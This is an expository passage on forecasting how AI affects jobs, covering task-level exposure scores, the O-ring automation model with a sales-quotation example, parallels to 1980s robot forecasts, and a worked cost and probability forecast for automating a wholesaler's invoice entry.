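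Even the full list of task scores isn't enough to predict who gains and who loses. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models workers who have different skills at different tasks and choose their occupations accordingly. Freund and Mann grouped O*NET's roughly 19,000 tasks into 38 kinds. Since O*NET doesn't record hours, they had a language model estimate how workers in each occupation divide their time, and they compared such estimates with workers' time diaries. Workers spent more than half their time on one kind of task in only 2% of occupations.

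They then simulated language models automating the most exposed information-processing tasks. Office workers who had been especially good at processing records lost their advantage, moved to other occupations and earned less. Colleagues who were better with customers stayed and earned more, because they could spend more time with them. The largest gains went to people who had previously avoided office jobs because they were poor at handling records. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rose, but largely because different people now held the jobs.

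The sizes of these gains and losses are uncertain because they come from a model, and because Freund and Mann estimated workers' skills from the job histories of a group of Americans first surveyed in 1979. Even so, an occupation-level forecast that correctly predicted higher average pay for record clerks would have misled the clerk who was best at keeping records.

### When one weak task spoils the result

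Exposure scores usually add tasks together, which assumes that doing one badly doesn't affect the value of the others. Michael Kremer's O-ring model (1993) multiplies them instead, so failure at one task can make the rest worthless. Kremer named the model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (2026), by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, applies the idea to automation and adds that automating one task gives a worker more time to do the others well.

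Suppose a sales clerk spends six hours preparing a price quotation for a large steel order. The clerk works out the materials, prices them and writes the terms, and the quotation is usable only if all three parts are right. The clerk gets a part right 90% of the time after spending two hours on it, 95% after three hours and 98% after six. If mistakes are independent, a clerk who does all three parts, spending two hours on each, produces a usable quotation 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. The table shows what happens when an AI system takes over some of the parts.

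| Parts done by AI | Clerk's hours on each remaining part | Usable quotations if AI is right 85% of the time | Usable quotations if AI is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 73% | 73% |
| One | 3 | 77% | 86% |
| Two | 6 | 71% | 88% |
| All three | – | 61% | 86% |

When the AI gets each part right 85% of the time, it is worse than the clerk at all three. Handing it one part still raises the share of usable quotations, because the clerk takes more care over the other two, but handing over a second part lowers the share again. A forecaster who compared the AI and the clerk task by task would expect the firm not to use the AI at all. For the best quality, the AI would have to be right at least 81% of the time to take over the first part, 92% for the second and 98% for the third, even though the three parts are equally difficult.

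The last part is therefore the hardest to automate just because it is the last. This is a reason to expect whole occupations to be automated later than their average task. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that scores which add up tasks will overstate displacement when the tasks depend on one another in this way. However, wages weaken this protection. With a 95% AI, the firm loses only about three usable quotations in a hundred by doing without the clerk and saves six hours' pay on every quotation, which many firms would accept.

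The model can't explain the 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey, because if a machine does every task better than people, there is no task it does badly enough to need a person. One Metaculus forecaster reasons similarly, expecting the effect the model describes to limit job losses in 2030 but AI's progress to outweigh it by 2035.

### How far the trades are a guide

Setting matters for software, as it did for welding. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test in which agents worked on the private code of real companies, each with its own rules and coding practices. The best agent's success rate was 38.8%, but this figure is rough because it comes from only about 80 attempts at ten tasks, and Specific Labs designed the test itself. Like "weld", "fix the billing code" is a poor description of a task if it leaves out whose code it is and how much of it depends on unwritten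 rules.

Someone also has to check the AI's work, as welders and finishers check a machine's. When OpenAI released its mathematical results in October 2026, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Formal proofs are much easier to check because a computer can do it, but few office tasks have anything similar. The person who reviews a contract summary may have to read the contract, and then producing the summary faster saves little time.

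The analogy is weaker when it comes to cost. In the early 1980s a factory that wanted a second machine-loading robot had to pay for another robot and another installation. A software firm can sell the same system to a thousand customers. If developing it takes *D* hours of work, *N* customers share the cost, and each needs *L* hours of local set-up, then the set-up per customer is

*D*/*N* + *L*.

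If a system takes 10,000 hours to develop and 30 hours of local work for each customer, the total per customer is 10,030 hours with one customer, 40 with a thousand and about 30 with a million. Copying the system spreads the development hours across customers, but each firm still has to connect the system to its records, write down its rules and decide who approves the results. Unlike welding robots, which did not make their own fixtures, AI may eventually do much of this local work too.

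Running the system also costs money each time. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A firm paying those prices would need to save a lot of researchers' time to justify them. But it could stop paying at any time, whereas a factory that bought a robot had to spend most of the money up front.

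A single model also covers many tasks. Factories bought different machines for assembly and welding, so Hunt and Hunt could be too optimistic about assembly robots and roughly right about welding robots. But programmers, clerks and translators can all get a better language model on the same day. Errors in task-level forecasts for AI are therefore more likely to go in the same direction, and adding up hundreds of tasks won't cancel them out. Adoption can also spread differently, because a clerk who already uses a model to write letters can try it on a spreadsheet without buying another machine.

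The speed of change is probably the biggest difference. In the invented three-hour example, an agent had to succeed more than a third of the time to be worth using. At OpenAI's rates for two-to-four-hour tasks, it would not have been worth using in March 2026 but would have been in October. Hunt and Hunt could expect their description of the robots of 1982 to be useful for several years, whereas task ratings for AI may be out of date before they have been averaged.

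Forecasters in the early 1980s expected American factories to buy more robots than they did. In contrast, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who made predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue. Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption, because it also depends on prices and on experiments that firms later abandon. Even so, lowering every AI forecast because the robot forecasts had been too high would have made the revenue forecasts worse.

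Accurate short-term forecasts don't show that a forecaster is right about the long term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that both groups did about equally well on the 2025 questions. They roughly agreed on the next year's test scores but disagreed about what those scores would mean for the rest of the economy.

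### A forecast for one office task

In this example, which uses invented figures, a steel wholesaler supplies the railing shop and hundreds of similar customers. One of the tasks of its three accounts clerks is to match suppliers' invoices to the wholesaler's orders and enter them in the accounts. "Process invoices" would be too vague to forecast. Of 2,000 invoices a month, 1,500 are routine. They come from regular suppliers, include an order number and take a clerk four minutes each. The other 500 involve missing order numbers, part deliveries or disputed prices, and take twelve minutes each. Each group takes 100 hours a month.

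A checkable forecast might read: "By 31 December 2027, an AI system will be able to enter at least 95% of this firm's routine invoices without help, get no more than 0.5% of those wrong, and cost less than $1,000 a month to run." It leaves out the 500 difficult invoices because a clerk would have to check each one so closely that the system might save no time.

If the system just meets the standard, it enters 1,425 invoices a month and makes about seven mistakes. Suppose a clerk spends two minutes checking one entry in ten, and each mistake takes an hour to sort out with the supplier.

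| Work left for the clerks on routine invoices | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| Entering the 75 invoices the system passes back | 5.0 |
| Checking a tenth of the system's entries | 4.8 |
| Correcting mistakes | 7.1 |
| Total (100 hours by hand) | 16.9 |

The system saves 83 hours a month, worth about $2,900 at $35 an hour for a clerk. Running it costs 30 cents per invoice plus $500 for upkeep, or $950 a month, which leaves about $1,950. If connecting it to the firm's accounts costs $15,000, it pays for itself in about eight months.

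Reliability affects this result more than the price of the AI does. If 3% of the entries were wrong instead of 0.5%, correcting them would take 43 hours a month and the payback period would be 21 months. Above about 4.4%, the firm would lose money every month. Making the AI free to use would save only another $450. The result also depends on the number of invoices. A wholesaler with a tenth as many would save about $290 a month and pay $545, so it would lose money even if the system worked just as well.

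The firm can test reliability before buying, since it already knows how its clerks entered last year's invoices. Three months of records contain 4,500 routine invoices. If the system entered 4,275 of them and got 21 wrong, its true error rate would probably lie between 0.3% and 0.75%. A factory could rarely test a robot on its past work so cheaply. The firm should use records that the supplier has not already used to adjust the system, and it should repeat the test when the model changes.

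The forecaster can then give separate probabilities for feasibility, adoption and jobs. Invoices are standard documents and the firm can measure the errors, so a forecaster might put an 85% chance on a suitable system existing by the end of 2027. Adoption is less certain because the managers may be busy, their accounting software may be hard to connect, or their auditor may object. If the firm has a 60% chance of installing a suitable system by the end of 2028, given that one exists by the end of 2027, the overall chance of adoption is 0.85 × 0.60, or 51%. This ignores systems that first become good enough during 2028.

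A saving of 83 hours is about half of one clerk's month. The firm, which has three clerks, might use that time to chase late payments, or it might not replace the next clerk who leaves. If there is a 30% chance that it leaves the position unfilled once the system is in use, the chance that AI invoice entry removes a job there by the end of 2028 is about 15%. A national forecast for accounts clerks would require estimates of how many firms have enough routine invoices to justify the system's cost, and how much more business those firms expect.

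The wholesaler may also avoid the task. If its suppliers sent invoices as data with the order number filled in, ordinary accounting software could match most of them, and the firm would have little use for AI on the routine ones. The forecaster should therefore test the AI and also ask the suppliers whether they plan to send invoices this way.
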